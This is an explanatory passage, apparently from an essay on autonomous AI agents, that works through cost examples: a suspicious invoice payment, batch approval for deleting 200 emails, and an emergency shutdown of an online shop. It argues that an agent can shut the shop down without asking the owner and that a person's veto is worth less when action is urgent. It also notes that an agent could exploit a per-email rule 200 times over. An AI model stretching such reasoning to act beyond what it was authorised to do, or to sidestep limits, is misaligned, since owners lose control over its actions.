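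If the invoice gives a new bank account, however, the agent should hold the payment until the owner answers, because fraudsters often send false account details in a supplier's name. If the chance of a wrong payment is one in ten, paying without an answer loses about $100 on average, which is more than the $25 fee for holding the payment. The agent should also suggest that the owner confirm the new details by phoning a number they already had, since an owner who looks only at a forged invoice is likely to approve it.

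### A mass deletion

Deleting 200 old emails is never urgent, so the agent can move them to the trash and then report it, but should ask and wait before deleting them permanently. A countdown would add risk, and its only benefit to the owner would be a tidier inbox slightly sooner.

An agent deleting 200 emails should ask about the whole batch at once. Two hundred separate questions at $3 each would cost $600 and wear the owner out. The software should also assess the stakes of the batch as a whole, because a single misunderstanding can make all 200 deletions wrong. If a rule let the agent delete one email without approval, the agent could use it 200 times in a row, so the limit should apply to the total over a day.

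### An emergency shutdown

At three in the morning, an agent that monitors an online shop detects what looks like theft of the customer database. Taking the shop offline until morning would lose $2,000 in sales. Leaving it online during a real theft would cost $50,000, much of it borne by customers. Shutting down is therefore cheaper on average if the alert has more than a 4% chance of being real, and asking the sleeping owner first would only give a thief more time.

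Whether to add a one-minute countdown before a shutdown depends on whether an engineer is on duty to cancel it. Suppose 30% of alerts are real and a minute's delay during a real theft costs $1,000, so the countdown costs $300 per alert on average. If an engineer on duty would cancel half of the needless shutdowns, the countdown saves $700. If nobody is on duty, it saves nothing, and the agent should shut the shop down at once and announce it.

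But if the engineer also cancelled more than about 3% of the necessary shutdowns by mistake, the countdown would do more harm than good. A fallible person's veto is worth less when the right action is more obvious and urgent, and the toddler's off switch is a more extreme example of this.

The owner should approve this kind of shutdown in advance and decide exactly what it covers. Turning off a shop is fairly safe because staff can turn it on again, but turning off a hospital's systems could injure patients. An agent there might have permission to disconnect only the affected computer while it calls someone.

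This sorting doesn't apply when the person orders the agent itself to stop. The software should then stop the agent immediately, without a countdown or a request to confirm.
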